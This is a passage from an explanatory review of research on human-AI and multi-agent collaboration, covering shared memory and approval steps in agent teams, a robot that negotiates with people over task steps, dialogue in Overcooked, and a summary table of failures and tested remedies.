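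The study tested two ways of organizing the teams, separately and together. With shared memory, the team began by writing down who knew what, who was responsible for what, and what evidence the answer needed. With approval steps, certain actions took effect only after a particular member agreed. When the two were combined, the team itself chose which actions needed approval and from whom. The table shows average performance on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent working alone scored 0.71.

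| | With data colleague | With research colleague | With both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added structure | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Shared memory only | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Approval steps only, approvers fixed in advance | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Shared memory and approval steps | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

Adding both colleagues without any structure gave the worst score, although those teams exchanged more messages than any other unstructured team. In one task, the team had to find the century in which copper use first peaked. The data colleague asked for broader evidence, but the agent carried on with its own method and answered the 9th century BCE instead of the 35th. In a team with both kinds of structure, the colleague checked the work before the agent could write its answer, and the agent revised its calculation.

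As with the human reviewers of AI-written stories, advice seems to have little effect unless the work can't go on without it.

Each average has a standard error of 0.05 to 0.07, so the structured three-member team's lead over the lone agent could easily be chance. Its 0.13 lead over the unstructured team is more convincing. The structured team also sent about 18 messages per session, compared with 6, and a person might not have the patience for that. When another model scored how well evidence supported the answers, the structured team still scored lower than the lone agent (0.23 against 0.28).

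More fundamentally, the simulated colleagues could not supply any knowledge the agent lacked, because they were the same model with different instructions. A real archaeologist might improve the result even in a badly organized team, or approve the agent's work without looking at it. Kotalwar and colleagues present their results as a way to choose what to test with people, not as a substitute for such tests.

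### Robots that negotiate who does what

A partner that can identify the steps it can't do can ask for help with them. In *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) built a robot that divides household tasks by talking to the person it works with. Either can ask the other to take a step, and either can refuse.

For each step, the robot compares two costs:

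Cost if the robot does it = the robot's expected time, including failed attempts

Cost if the person does it = (α / p) × the person's expected time

Here α is the weight of a second of human effort relative to a second of the robot's, and p is the chance that the person will agree to help, which the robot estimates from the conversation so far. Suppose a step would take the person 15 seconds and the robot 40, and α is 2. If the person is sure to agree, the person's weighted time is 2 × 15 = 30 seconds, less than the robot's 40, so the robot asks for help. If p is only 0.5, the person's weighted time doubles to 60 and the robot does the step itself. If the robot nearly always fails at a step, its own weighted time is very high, so it will ask even a reluctant person.

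Eighteen people each worked with this robot and with one that left the division of work to a language model. They opened and poured out a package, assembled a toy car or packed a gift. Teams with the negotiating robot finished 78% of the tasks, compared with 28% for teams with the other robot (p = 0.007), and 78% of participants preferred the negotiating robot. One participant told it to open the package with scissors. The robot said it couldn't but offered to fetch the scissors, and the participant agreed to do the cutting.

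The negotiating robot's partners also did more of the work, taking 40% of the steps compared with 18%. Much of that was unavoidable because the robot could not do four of the eight steps in assembling the car. The language model, however, left people only 5% of the steps, and none of its teams finished.

The comparison doesn't show how much negotiation contributed, because only the negotiating robot had estimates of how often it would fail. In simulations, performance was slightly worse when only the robot could start a conversation, and much worse when only the person could. The robot's ability to ask for help therefore seems to have mattered most.

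Negotiation did not eliminate misunderstandings. While packing the gift, one participant asked the robot to lift the toy car so that the paper underneath could be straightened. The robot responded by talking about the lid and the ribbons. It could discuss who would do each step in its plan, but not a problem outside that plan.

The benefit of discussing who does what depends on what partners can see. Groholski, Gu and Gopalan (2026) tested this in *Dynamic Task Allocation with Dialogue*, using the game Overcooked with new orders arriving during play. Their agent estimates how likely each division of the work is and speaks only when its uncertainty is above a threshold. If two divisions are equally likely, its uncertainty is at the maximum and it says what it thinks each cook is doing. If one of the two is 90% likely, its uncertainty is about 47% of the maximum, so it would stay silent with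 a threshold of half the maximum.

Talking made little difference when the agents could see the whole kitchen, but when they could see only part of it, agents that couldn't talk took on average about 59% longer than those that could. Talking made up for the missing view, as it does between two people. But the games included no people, each version was run only six times, and the agents could not ask questions or correct each other.

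The table lists the main failures of mixed pairs and the changes researchers have tested for each. "Strong" means a change had a clear result with people in at least one task, but it may not work in others.

| Failure | Change tested | Tested with | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model ignores feedback and repeats mistakes | Repair instructions | AI pairs | Weak for mixed pairs |
| Person and model describe figures differently | Humanlike prompt | People | Strong that style changes, but little gain in accuracy |
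| Model's descriptions stay long | Reward for success and brevity | People as matchers | Strong when the model directs |
| Model's descriptions stay long | Training on television scripts | AI matcher | Moderate for brevity, untested with human matchers |
| Model guesses instead of asking | Training on simulated conversations | People | Strong for image requests, but not for knowing when to stop |
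| Misunderstandings go unnoticed | Shared view | People | Strong for accuracy, but no sign of learning |
| Advice never reaches the final answer | Shared memory and approval steps | Simulated people | Weak |
| Robot takes on steps it can't do | Negotiated division of work | People | Moderate, with a large effect but only 18 people |
| Agent has habits that people don't share | Varied practice partners | People | Strong in Overcooked |
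| AI instructions lead the work astray | Human instructor with AI selector | People | Strong for GPT-5 in one drawing task |
| People cooperate less with a known machine | Chat with a disclosed AI | People | Strong that chat helps, but unclear whether it removes a penalty |
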